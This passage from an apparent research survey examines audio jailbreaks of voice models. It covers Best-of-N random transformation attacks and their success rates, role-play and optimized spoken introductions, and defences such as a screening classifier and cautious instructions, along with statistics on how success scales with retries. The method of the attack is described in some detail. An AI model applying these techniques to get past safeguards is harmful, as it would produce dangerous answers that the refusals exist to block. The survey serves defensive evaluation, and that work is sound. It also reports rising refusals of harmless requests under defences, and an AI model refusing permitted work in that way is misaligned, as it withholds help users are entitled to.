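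The 22.9-point fall on SALMONN-13B may have the same cause. Both speed edits lie outside the range in which *Audio Jailbreak* found that requests keep their meaning. Yet most of the other models gave about as many harmful answers at 1.5 times speed as at normal speed, so they must have understood much of the speech. The range was found with one speech recognizer and may not hold for every voice model.

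A tester can tell the explanations apart by sorting the replies to harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers and everything else, then applying the same edit to harmless requests. If the model refuses more of the harmful requests and still answers the harmless ones correctly, the edit has improved its refusals. If its answers to the harmless requests also get worse, part of the apparent gain comes from mishearing. Neither the sweeps by Hughes and colleagues nor the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues included this comparison.

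### Why models react differently

Success collapses at extreme speeds because the speech becomes unintelligible, which probably also explains some of the large falls in the table. It cannot explain the rises, because a model has to understand a request to give a detailed harmful answer.

Hughes and colleagues conjecture that models become vulnerable when audio moves further outside the range covered in training. This is plausible if refusals come mostly from text-based training. If the conjecture is right, stronger edits should succeed more often, until the speech becomes unintelligible. Cheng and colleagues' pitch results only partly support this. Doubling an upward shift raised the success rate on seven of the nine models, but doubling a downward shift raised it on only four. The sweeps showed no steady trend with pitch, perhaps because training already covers most ordinary transformations.

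The conjecture also fits poorly with the results for Qwen2-Audio, where almost every edit reduced the number of harmful answers. Unfamiliar audio may make some models more cautious or just worse at answering.

Differences inside the models may also explain why edits affect some more than others. Cheng and colleagues plotted how three models represent edited recordings. All three encoders grouped the recordings by type of edit, so the encoder alone does not distinguish a robust model from a vulnerable one. The models differed in their later layers. In Qwen2-Audio, these layers brought the edited versions back close to the original. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, which was moderately affected by edits, the versions had only partly come together by layer 27. In SALMONN-7B, the most vulnerable of the three, recordings with different edits still formed separate groups at layer 31. A model whose later layers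 represent an edited request much like the original should either refuse both or answer both.

This fits the results well, but there are only three models, and the plots show only that the two things occur together. Cheng and colleagues call Qwen2-Audio "robust" because edits mostly did not raise the attack success rate, but several edits lowered it by 4 to 8 points, so the model did not treat edited and original requests alike.

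A recording's encoding also does not seem to predict whether it will get a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues ran 1,804 transformed recordings, half of which had succeeded against a Gemini model, through Whisper's encoder. The successes and failures were completely mixed together in the output. They then trained a classifier to predict success from the transformation settings and the encoding of the original recording. It scored 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Gemini's encoder may differ from Whisper's, so these results do not rule out a pattern in Gemini's own representations, but a defender without access to those representations would have trouble predicting which transformations are dangerous.

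The explanations are compatible. An edit shifts the encoder's output, and if the later layers do not correct the shift, the model may lose the words, or keep them but fail to recognize the request as one it should refuse. The outcome depends on the model's training, which would account for effects in both directions.

A similar pattern appears in behaviour unrelated to refusal. *Hearing is Believing* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user who is wrong. Background noise from a café or a forest did not consistently increase or decrease sycophancy, and speech rate had a modest effect with many exceptions.

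### What this means for a purifier

On most of the models tested, a single ordinary transformation raised or lowered the attack success rate by a few points at most. An operator therefore cannot assume that a purifier has no effect on plain harmful requests, or that a result from another model applies to their own. For example, adding machine noise to every incoming recording would have cut Qwen2-Audio's success rate from 16.8% to 10.7% but raised SALMONN-13B's to 59.9%. Even if the noise disrupted optimized perturbations, SALMONN-13B would have answered far more plain harmful requests.

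The transformations had the largest effects on open research models from 2023 and 2024, and little effect on the commercial models tested. But those commercial models are old too, and none of the tests included a current system such as GPT-Realtime-2. The operator has to measure the effect on the model in use, with the settings the purifier will draw from.

Even a careful measurement of a single transformation's average effect covers only an attacker's first attempt. The average can be near zero even when the effects on individual requests are large, because they can cancel out. If different transformations get the model to comply with different requests, an attacker who can try many of them may succeed much more often than the average suggests.

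## Repeated random sampling as an attack

Best-of-N sampling succeeds once a single random draw works on the request at hand, so it does not need a transformation that works on most requests. Hughes and colleagues released the method in December 2024 and published it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They found it while looking for weaknesses in voice models, then extended it to text and images.

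### Draw, ask, grade, repeat

The attacker draws random transformation settings, applies them to a recorded request, sends the result to the model and grades the answer. The attacker repeats this with new settings until the model gives a harmful answer or the attacker reaches N draws. The attack requires no access to the model's internals, and it doesn't use the results of failed draws to choose later settings.

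For the audio experiment, voice actors recorded the 159 HarmBench requests. Each draw combined six transformations: speed, pitch, volume and three kinds of background sound. Moderate settings were more likely than extreme ones. Only the loudness of the three background clips varied, whereas a real attacker could also use a wider variety of clips. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 7,200 draws per request and sampled the models' responses randomly, at temperature 1.

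GPT-4o graded the answers, and people then reviewed the ones it flagged as successful. They rejected 14% of the flagged answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 11% of those from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2% of those from GPT-4o. In some of the rejected answers, Gemini had described or transcribed the recording instead of answering it. Sampling had already stopped before the review, so these requests counted as failures even though later samples might have succeeded, which makes the final success rates slightly too low. However, the models could write at most 200 tokens, so a successful answer was not always a complete set of instructions.

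Best-of-N got harmful answers to 59% of the requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 71% on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 71% on GPT-4o's Realtime API (72% in the paper's introduction) and 87% on DiVA. The researchers switched off the Gemini service's optional safety filter because an attacker with the same access would do so.

All four models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a current commercial model. The experiments on why the attack worked are more likely to remain relevant, because they are about how random inputs and random answers combine.

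### More than asking again

At temperature 1, the attack might succeed through persistence alone, with the transformations adding nothing.

To test how much of the attack's success comes from repetition alone, Hughes and colleagues sent each untransformed recording 500 times. Best-of-N, which sent 500 randomly transformed versions instead, succeeded on 3 times as many requests on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as many on Gemini Pro. Repetition therefore explains only part of the attack's success, though not a negligible part.

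The transformations might help the attack because odd-sounding audio weakens refusals in general, or because the audio varies from one draw to the next. To distinguish these explanations, Hughes and colleagues ran the loop with fixed settings. Success still rose over 480 attempts, but much more slowly than with fresh settings each time, so most of the benefit came from variety.

Six kinds of transformation worked better than four, but an intermediate spread of settings worked better than either a narrower or a wider one. This is probably because a wide spread produces more recordings that are unintelligible to the model, which wastes draws.

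### How much depends on luck

Best-of-N still worked on every model tested, in text, images and audio, when the temperature was set to 0 (greedy decoding), so the attack does not depend entirely on the model's random choice of words. It lost more of its effectiveness in audio than in text. Hughes and colleagues, who ran the audio comparison with 1,200 draws, suggest that the services filter incoming sound heavily. Filtering would make the draws more alike by the time they reached the model, so the attack would rely more on the model's own randomness.

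Replays of the successful recordings suggest another reason. The researchers took the recordings that had worked on Gemini Flash and sent each one 200 more times at temperature 1. On average, a recording got a harmful answer in only about 15% of the replays, compared with 30% for successful text prompts and 25% for successful images. The median for audio was about 2%, far below the mean, which implies that a few recordings worked often and most hardly ever did.

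The low median shows that, for most of the recordings the search found, a harmful answer was a rare outcome that the attacker happened to catch. Greedy decoding removes many of these rare outcomes because it always picks the most likely next token. This would weaken the audio attack more than the text attack, whose successes were more repeatable.

Still, a recording that has worked once is much more likely to work than a random one. Hughes and colleagues' test of 480 random combinations used 76,320 recordings, and the data set they built from the successes contains 902. This implies an average success rate of at most about 1.2% per draw. The 15% success rate on replay is more than ten times that.

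Part of the gap must come from the requests, because some are easier to get answered than others and supply more of the successes. The ranking of requests by difficulty is partly shared between models. The researchers measured difficulty as the share of the 480 combinations that failed on a request, and its correlation between Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro was 0.58 for the human recordings.

But the exact waveform matters too. The speed-changing software is slightly random, so applying the same settings to the same request twice gives two files that sound identical but differ in more than half of their samples. Replaying a successful file worked 14.6% of the time, while a second file made from the same request with the same settings worked 9.7% of the time. This drop must come from differences that people cannot hear. Larger changes to the request before transforming it reduced the success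 rate further. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" cut it to 2.5%, and speeding the request up by 10% cut it by a factor of ten.

This fragility resembles that of an optimized perturbation, although the attacker did not optimize the audio against the model. A Best-of-N attacker can more easily replace an attack that stops working, because drawing new random samples avoids the long computation that an optimized perturbation may require.

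### No setting that works on everything

The loop may instead slowly find one especially effective combination of settings. If so, an attacker could reuse it on every request, and a defender could learn to recognize it.

The test with 480 combinations rules this out for the settings it covered, since none of them worked on more than 4% of the requests. More directed searches did little better. One method added transformations one at a time, keeping whichever helped most. It raised the success rate on the 60 requests used for the search but not on a separate set. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly shifts its sampling towards settings that have done well, showed no steady improvement even on borderline requests that got harmful answers in 40% to 60% of attempts.

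Such methods work only when settings similar to a successful one also succeed, so that each step can build on the last. The replay tests suggest that this is rarely true here. Hughes and colleagues also found no link between a request's topic and the settings that worked on it. At least on these models, a defender therefore can't make a random purifier safe by excluding a short list of dangerous settings, because many different combinations succeed, each on only a few requests.

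### Ten open models under greedy decoding

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues tested repeated sampling on more recent models. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used speech software to read them to ten open voice models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, all using greedy decoding.

This setup separates the effect of changing the audio from random variation in the model's responses better than the tests on commercial services do. Replaying the unchanged recording achieves almost nothing here, so any large gain must come from changes to the recording.

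Each harmful request had 20 versions. The first was unaltered, and the other 19 used random combinations of transformations, including tempo, pitch and volume changes, filtering, background noise, echo, compression and added silence. About 56 million combinations were possible, so 19 draws covered almost none of them. A request counted as a success if any of its 20 versions got a harmful answer.

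The researchers also checked that the altered speech remained intelligible. In a trial of 160 altered recordings, the speech recognizer Whisper had an average word error rate of 1.9%. In the main experiment, they regenerated the original recording whenever any of its altered versions had a word error rate above 25%. Badly garbled requests can therefore account for few of the models' answers.

The average attack success rate rose from 7.1% with one plain recording to 22.3% with 20 versions. The table gives the results for each model and for two further tests, one that varied the voice and language and one that added a written instruction to be careful. All figures are percentages.

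| Model | Plain recording | 20 waveform versions | 20 voice and language versions | 20 waveform versions, with instruction | Harmless requests refused, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 62 | 55 | 1 | 6 → 53 |
| Voxtral Small | 19 | 40 | 66 | 2 | 1 → 51 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 37 | 60 | 7 | 5 → 14 |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7 | 34 | 59 | 1 | 12 → 59 |
| Voxtral Mini | 6 | 24 | 53 | 6 | 10 → 29 |
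| Phi-4-multimodal | 2 | 13 | 53 | 1 | 24 → 62 |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 56 → 75 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 3 | 32 | 0 | 18 → 52 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 3 | 44 | 2 | 14 → 26 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 25 → 40 |
| Average | 7.1 | 22.3 | 45.8 | 2.2 | 17.1 → 46.1 |

Individual models varied widely around the average. Twenty waveform versions got harmful answers to 62% of the requests on Audio Flamingo 3 but only 1% on Qwen3-Omni. Model size does not explain the difference. Qwen3-Omni is the largest model tested, but the second largest, Voxtral Small, was among the most vulnerable.

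A general tendency to refuse may explain more. The five models on which the waveform attack worked best refused at most 12% of harmless requests without the added instruction, while the other five refused between 14% and 56%. MOSS-Audio 4B, which had the highest rate, probably resists the attack partly because it refuses so many requests of any kind. Ten models are too few to be sure, and Fun-Audio-Chat resisted waveform changes while refusing only 14% of harmless requests.

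The results do not show whether the altered recordings were more dangerous on average than the original. Feng and colleagues counted only the best of 20 outcomes for the attacker, and a success rate measured this way can rise even if most alterations make a harmful answer less likely. The 22.3% is therefore not the success rate to expect when an attacker sends a single recording to a model protected by a purifier.

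The measurement has two possible sources of error. The first, randomness that greedy decoding does not remove, seems to be small. When the researchers placed a screening classifier in front of the models, the measured success rate rose on a few of them by one or two requests in a hundred. A classifier that only blocks requests cannot cause such a rise, so these differences roughly indicate the variation between runs.

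The second is the grading, which an automatic judge did without a person reviewing every success. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a safe answer for a harmful one. If it did so for one safe answer in 200 and its errors were independent, about 10% of requests would get at least one false flag in 20 attempts. On Qwen3-Omni, it flagged an answer to only one request in 100, after 20 versions of each. The judge therefore seldom mistakes a clear refusal for a harmful answer, although it might make more mistakes with models that give vaguer replies. Its agreement with human graders on a sample was high, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

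### Changing the voice and the language

Feng and colleagues' other form of Best-of-N sampling did much better, with an average success rate of 45.8%. The researchers had the speech software read the request again in a different way instead of altering a finished recording. Each version had its own combination of language, accent, emotion, speaking rate, and speaker's age and gender. The first version was again the default recording.

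Changing the language is a different manipulation because it can change the words. The researchers used ten languages and translated the request before the software read it aloud. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and 100 of those were the unaltered defaults. A model whose safety training was mostly in English could fail on a German or Korean request for reasons unrelated to acoustics.

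The gap between the two results is widest for some of the models that best resisted waveform changes. On Qwen3-Omni, the success rate was 1% with waveform changes and 24% with changes of voice and language. On Fun-Audio-Chat, the rates were 3% and 44%. Audio Flamingo 3 was the only model on which waveform changes had the higher success rate.

The experiment cannot show how much of the 45.8% came from translation and how much from the voice, because every draw could change both. Feng and colleagues counted the languages, accents and emotions among the successes and found many of each. They caution that these counts do not measure the effect of any one feature.

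An attacker can translate a request or choose a new voice, but a purifier would do neither because it has to preserve what the user said. The 22.3% is therefore the more relevant figure for judging random audio transformations, though the 45.8% shows that an attacker can vary other things.

### A screening model and a cautious instruction

Feng and colleagues repeated both attacks with two defences in place. One was VoiceShield, a small classifier built on Whisper that blocks recordings it classifies as harmful before they reach the voice model. The other was a written instruction for the voice model to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones normally.

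For requests that openly used jailbreak wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, VoiceShield cut the success rate from 17.6% to 0.4%. It did little against repeated sampling. The success rate fell from 22.3% to 18.9% when the attack varied the waveform, and from 45.8% to 44.1% when it varied the voice and language. VoiceShield also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 17.1% to 30.7%.

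VoiceShield removed 38% of the successes that plain recordings achieved on the first try, but only 15% of those achieved with up to 20 waveform versions. One explanation is that the attacker searches against the classifier and the model at once. If the classifier blocks one version, the next may get through, and each version that gets through is another chance to jailbreak the model.

The instruction was far more effective, reducing attack success to 2.2% with waveform changes and 9.8% with changes of voice and language. But it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests, as the table shows. Some of these requests concern sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin, so a service that receives more ordinary requests might have fewer refusals.

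The trade-off varied between models. On MiDashengLM, the instruction cut the attack's success rate with waveform changes from 37% to 7% and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 9 percentage points. On Audio Flamingo 3, it cut the success rate from 62% to 1%, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. The instruction backfired in one case, on MOSS-Audio 4B, where the success rate with changes of voice and language rose from 12% to 22%.

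The 2.2% figure also applies only to an attacker who stops after 20 versions. Hughes and colleagues allowed 7,200, and Feng and colleagues did not test the instruction against that many.

### Time, and cheaper attacks

Twenty waveform versions took 58.5 seconds per request on Feng and colleagues' equipment, compared with 3.3 seconds for one plain recording. Editing the audio files one after another took more than half of the 58.5 seconds. Changing the voice and language took 74.8 seconds, mostly because the software had to generate new speech.

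Waiting a minute is unlikely to deter somebody who wants one harmful answer, but a much longer wait might. At the same speed, trying 7,200 waveform versions of a single request would take nearly six hours, though an attacker could run many at once.

Changing the wording was often faster than changing the waveform. When Feng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request as a role-play and then read it aloud once, the success rate was 37.6%, at 11.9 seconds per request. That was a higher success rate than 20 waveform versions achieved, in about a fifth of the time.

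Hughes and colleagues found something similar on the Gemini models. They had GPT-4o write spoken introductions designed to weaken refusals, then revise them based on how many requests got harmful answers. The best introduction got harmful answers to 76.7% of the requests on Gemini Flash without any audio transformation, more than Best-of-N achieved with thousands of draws. On Gemini Pro, the best introduction reached only 34.0%.

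The two methods also work better together. With an introduction added, Best-of-N needed 24 draws on Gemini Flash and 31 on Gemini Pro to match the success rates it had reached after 6,000 draws without one. The introduction raised the final success rate from 70% to 94% on Gemini Flash and from 59% to 87% on Gemini Pro. Writing and testing the introductions took effort, but an attacker can reuse a good one on many requests.

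Random transformations are therefore seldom the most efficient attack. Their advantage is that they require no skill with words and leave the request intact.

### Voice models released in 2026

Developers' own safety reports give less detail on repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the company's voice models introduced in July 2026, which can listen and speak at the same time. Internal and external testers tried "audio-specific perturbations", among other things, on the models without their surrounding safeguards. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no success rate for repeated random transformations.

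Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the safety summary for a voice model released in March, mentions adversarial testing only in general terms and gives no jailbreak rates. The model already has a successor, Gemini 3.8 Audio, whose document is listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* with the date 24 September 2026.

Current services also have safeguards around the model that were absent from the experiments. OpenAI monitors conversations and halts unsafe ones, and it may degrade the service for people who repeatedly abuse it, at least for biological and chemical risks. A Best-of-N attacker would have to get past the monitoring on each draw and would leave a record of many near-identical harmful requests.

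## How small chances add up over many attempts

In the audio tests by Hughes and colleagues, at most about 1.2% of random draws against the Gemini models produced a harmful answer. Yet with 7,200 draws per request, more than half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Neither figure can be calculated from the other without knowing how much the requests differ.

### The chance over N draws

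Let p be the chance that one random draw on a particular request gets a harmful answer. The draw fails with chance 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N draws is close to N × p while N is much smaller than 1/p, so doubling the number of draws nearly doubles the chance. It reaches about 63% when N equals 1/p and about 95% when N equals 3/p. A request with p = 0.02 needs about 50 draws to reach 63%, while one with p = 0.001 needs about 1,000.

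The attempts can fairly be treated as independent if the attacker picks new settings and starts a new conversation each time, since the model then has no record of earlier attempts. This assumption no longer holds if the service reacts to repeated attempts, for example by suspending the account.

Each request has its own p, which also depends on the model and on the range of settings. For a set of K requests, the expected success rate is the average over the requests:

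success(N) = (1/K) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N].

Suppose 60 of 100 requests have p = 0, 30 have p = 0.001 and 10 have p = 0.02. The average chance per draw is (30 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.02) ÷ 100, or 0.23%. The table compares how many of these requests break with how many would break if all 100 had a 0.23% chance.

| Draws per request | Broken, of the 30 with p = 0.001 | Broken, of the 10 with p = 0.02 | Success rate | Success rate if every p were 0.0023 |
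|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 11.5% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 10.0 | 29% | 90% |
| 7,200 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 40% | almost 100% |

The 0.23% is the share of draws that produce a harmful answer, while the 40% is the share of requests that produce at least one. If the attacker made all 7,200 draws on each of the 100 requests, without stopping at the first success, about 1,656 of the 720,000 draws would produce harmful answers, or 0.23%. The ten easiest requests would account for 1,440 of those answers, and the next thirty for about seven each. The success rate counts each of these 40 requests once, however many harmful answers it produced, so it is 40%.

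This is also why the last column is too high. Once a request has broken, further successes on it don't raise the success rate. When some requests are easier to break than others, more of the successes are repeats of this kind than if every request had the same average chance. Assuming equal chances therefore overstates the success rate for any N above 1 whenever the chances differ between requests.

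### Testing the equal-chance assumption

This error can be large. On ten open models, Feng and colleagues got harmful answers to 7.1% of requests with one plain recording and to 22.3% with 20 versions. If every draw on every request had a 7.1% chance of success, 20 draws would succeed on about 77% of requests (1 − 0.929^20).

Part of the gap comes from differences between models. Applying the formula to each model's own plain rate and averaging the ten results gives about 51%, still more than twice the observed figure. Differences between requests on the same model could explain the rest.

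Another explanation is possible because the 7.1% is the rate for the unaltered recording, not for an average random draw. If altering a recording usually made a harmful answer less likely, the same chance of about 1.25% on every draw would be enough to produce 22.3%. The published averages do not rule this out.

Hughes and colleagues report that their text attack on Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded on 11.1% of requests after 100 draws, 29.6% after 1,000 and 49.7% after 10,000. If every request had the same chance of being broken on each draw, and about half were still unbroken after 10,000 draws, only about 0.7% would have been broken in the first 100. The measured success rate rises much sooner and then slows down, as expected if some requests are far easier to break than others.

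The same requests tend to be hard to break on different models, in text as in audio. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many random draws each took to break, with unbroken requests tied for last. The rank correlation between most pairs of text models was 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Repeating the attack on GPT-4o-mini with new random draws gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from two different models matched almost as closely as rankings from two runs on one model. Difficulty also depends on a model's safeguards, since the correlations fell to 0.3 to 0.5 for a model trained with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers.

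The number of draws needed to jailbreak the same request often varied by several orders of magnitude between runs. Within a run, the number needed was spread roughly evenly across requests on a logarithmic scale, so about as many requests first succeeded between 10 and 100 draws as between 100 and 1,000. Real requests thus seem to vary continuously in difficulty, unlike the sharply separated groups in the worked example.

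Because of these differences, draws on different requests are not interchangeable. In the worked example, an attacker who makes ten draws on each of the 100 requests will break about two of them. If the attacker instead uses all 1,000 draws on one request, the chance of success is practically 100% if it is one of the ten easiest, 63% if it is one of the next thirty and zero if it is one of the other sixty.

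### The fitted power law

Hughes and colleagues found that one formula fits the growth in success on many models, for text, images and audio:

−log(success) = aN^(−b).

The logarithm is natural, and its negative is 4.6 when the success rate is 1%, 0.69 when it is 50% and zero when it is 100%, so a falling value means a more successful attack. The formula is a straight line when plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes.

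The constant a sets the success rate at N = 1, which is e^(−a), so a larger a means that a single draw is less likely to work. The constant b determines how fast the attack improves. Each tenfold increase in draws multiplies −log(success) by 10^(−b), which is 0.56 when b is 0.25. On many of the models b was similar while a varied widely, so those models differed more in their starting success rate than in how quickly it grew.

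In the text results on Gemini 1.5 Pro, −log(success) fell from 2.20 after 100 draws to 1.22 after 1,000. That is a factor of 0.56, which makes the exponent b about 0.26. If another tenfold increase in draws has the same effect, the value after 10,000 draws will be 0.68, which gives a forecast success rate of 50.8%, compared with an observed rate of 49.7%.

Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts systematically by fitting the line to the first 1,000 draws and comparing its extension with the final result. The forecasts were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points for audio at 7,200 draws, 6.3 for images at 7,200 and 4.4 for text at 10,000. An error of 2.5 points is small enough to be useful for estimating the risk to a voice model, though the forecast covers only about seven times as many draws as the data. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final success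 rate.

### Where the power law comes from

No single request follows this formula. For one request, −log(success) is close to (1 − p)^N once N is large, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how the average over many requests can still follow a power law. They used data from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which several of them also worked on, and from models that repeatedly attempted mathematical problems.

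After N draws, most requests with p well above 1/N have broken, and most with p well below 1/N have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the share with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, the unbroken share is proportional to N^(−b). When nearly all requests have broken, the unbroken share almost equals −log(success), so −log(success) also falls as N^(−b), which is the fitted law. Each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with N, but the overall unbroken share falls more slowly because some requests have a much smaller p than others.

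Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large N, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. When b is small, many requests have p close to zero, so the attack makes slow progress later on. The theory also accounts for an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which the attack improved faster than any power law. Every request on that model succeeded within the permitted number of draws, so there was no large group of very hard requests to slow the attack.

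Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, a separate team from the authors of the voice model survey, reach the same kind of law by a different route. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the unbroken share is then proportional to N^(−α), so α does the work of b. (A comment in the paper on how many attempts an attacker needs has this reversed. A small α means slow growth.)

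Tests of the method covered two text models and three kinds of attack. From 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success frequency as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns zero chance of success to every request that failed in all of the first 100 attempts, but many of those requests succeeded later.

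Feng, Liu and colleagues also found that an attack that is less successful on a single attempt can be more successful over many. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the letters of a request at first worked less often than text written by a model trained to produce jailbreaks. The random changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the model-written text.

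### Why the fit does not prove that every request eventually breaks

A power law of this form approaches a 100% success rate as N grows without limit, whatever data it is fitted to. Hughes and colleagues suggest on the basis of this limit that Best-of-N sampling may eventually break any request, though they add that the trend would need to be confirmed at much larger N. However, if a share z of requests has p = 0, the success rate can never exceed 1 − z. Schaeffer and colleagues' theorems and the Beta distribution both exclude such requests by assumption.

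The worked example shows how easily a fitted line can miss a limit on the success rate. Sixty of its 100 requests can never break, so the rate cannot exceed 40%. A line through the success rates at 100 and 1,000 draws has b = 0.24, close to the value for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It predicts 46% at 7,200 draws, when the true rate is 40%. That six-point error would not look alarming next to the published errors, but at a million draws the line predicts 79% and the true rate is still 40%.

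Real models don't necessarily have such a large immune group. The forecast in the example is too high, whereas Hughes and colleagues' forecasts for the most vulnerable models were too low, which suggests that few requests are immune on those models. A small immune group would be much harder to detect, because one request in 159 changes the success rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

The forecasts also depend on what the forecaster assumes about requests that have not yet succeeded. Hughes and colleagues estimated the average curve by repeatedly resampling their recorded attempts, which gives these requests no chance of ever succeeding, and they think this is one reason for the low forecasts. When they gave these requests small positive chances instead, the error for text fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But for images, the new forecasts were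 too high by 32 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both assumptions fit the early data but lead to very different forecasts.

Running more draws can lower the upper bound on a request's chance of success per draw, p, but cannot show that p is zero. If all 7,200 draws of a request fail, p is below about 0.04% with 95% confidence, but it could still be one in a million or zero. A curve that levels off does not settle this either. Some of Hughes and colleagues' curves levelled off only because human reviewers had rejected some of the successes.

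For many purposes, an attack that needs an enormous number of attempts to succeed is hardly different from one that never succeeds. If the trend for text attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro continued indefinitely, reaching 95% success would take hundreds of millions of random attempts per request.

### Two sources of chance

So far p has combined the attacker's random choice of transformation with any randomness in the model's choice of words. To separate the two, let q be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to one specific recording. Then p is the average of q over all the transformed recordings the attacker might draw.

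The same p can arise in different ways. Suppose a request has p = 0.02. If every version has q = 0.02, the randomness comes entirely from the model's choice of words, and 100 attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, whether they repeat one version or use 100 new ones. If instead one version in 50 always works and the others never do, the randomness comes entirely from the transformation. Sending 100 new versions still has an 87% chance of success, but picking one version at random and sending it 100 times has only a 2% chance.

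Most cases under random sampling fall between these extremes. On average, trying new versions succeeds at least as often as replaying one randomly chosen version, for the same reason that an uneven spread of p lowers the success rate. This fits Hughes and colleagues' finding that success grew more slowly when they kept the transformation settings fixed.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) removes most of the randomness in word choice and pushes q towards 0 or 1. When Hughes and colleagues sent unaltered text requests 500 times at temperature 0, the success rate stayed flat on every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also replayed altered text prompts that had worked once, and at temperature 0 each prompt tended to either work or fail almost every time. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, individual prompts became much more predictable, but the average success rate hardly changed, from 46% of replays at temperature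 1 to 52% at temperature 0.

Even with the temperature set to 0, the transformations are still random, and for text that randomness is often enough for the attack to succeed. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the text attack's final success rate by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The drop was larger for audio.

Still, Feng and colleagues' experiment with greedy decoding shows that transformations can also be enough in audio. Counting each request on each model separately, the plain recording broke the model in 71 of 1,000 cases. In another 152, at least one of the 19 altered versions did, nearly always presumably because of the change in the audio.

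A model that samples at random usually gives any answer at least a tiny probability, unless the service excludes unlikely tokens, so p is rarely exactly zero. Under greedy decoding, p is the share of possible versions of the request that get a harmful answer. If none of them does, p is zero, and an attacker who keeps drawing from the same set will not succeed.

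## Does a random purifier help an attacker who can retry?

The argument that a random purifier can help an attacker has four premises:

1. The purifier makes the model's answer depend on a random draw.
2. For some harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse, some draws lead to a harmful answer.
3. Each attempt gets a fresh draw.
4. The attacker can retry and see the result.

If all four hold, an attacker can resend the same unaltered recording until one of the purifier's random transformations makes the attack work, so the defence performs the random search that the attacker would otherwise have to run.

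Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe this problem for image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They call it the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. Their attacker never improves the input between attempts and only needs to see the classifier's decision.

### How well the premises hold

A random purifier can help an attacker who retries only if the model responds differently to different versions of a recording, as the voice models tested so far do. In the replay tests by Hughes and colleagues, even inaudible differences between two files changed how often a harmful request got an answer. The researchers suggest that random changes work as an attack because they widen the range of answers the model might give. A purifier's changes could do the same. The size of the effect depends on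 the settings, and a defender would probably choose gentler ones than an attacker.

The best evidence that some draws turn refusals into harmful answers comes from Feng and colleagues' tests under greedy decoding. When the unaltered recording failed to get a harmful answer, at least one of 19 altered versions succeeded in 16% of cases. That figure could be too high for a purifier, since a defender might not use all the same transformations. But it could be too low for an attacker who keeps retrying, because a request that gets a harmful answer on 0.5% of draws has a 91% chance of failing on all 19.

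The operator decides whether the purifier draws new random settings for each attempt. The simplest program does so whenever audio arrives, so the assumption of a new draw per attempt holds unless someone designs the purifier differently.

Anyone with an account can usually retry and read the answer. Retrying can reveal that a defence is random. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated attackers who sent each test input to a randomized classifier several times and discarded inputs that got inconsistent answers. This raised their success rate by 16.7%.

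Attackers who play a sound to somebody else's assistant may get only one attempt and never learn whether it worked. But as Sadasivan and colleagues point out, one sound in a public place can reach many people's devices. If each device's purifier makes its own random draw, a perturbation that survives 5% of draws would affect about five assistants in a hundred. Reaching many devices can therefore substitute for retrying if the attacker will accept any victim, but not if they want to reach a particular person.

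### Three cases

Even if all the premises hold, whether a random purifier helps the attacker depends on the input and on what else the attacker can do. The three cases below use assumed success rates, not experimental results.

#### Optimized audio, one attempt

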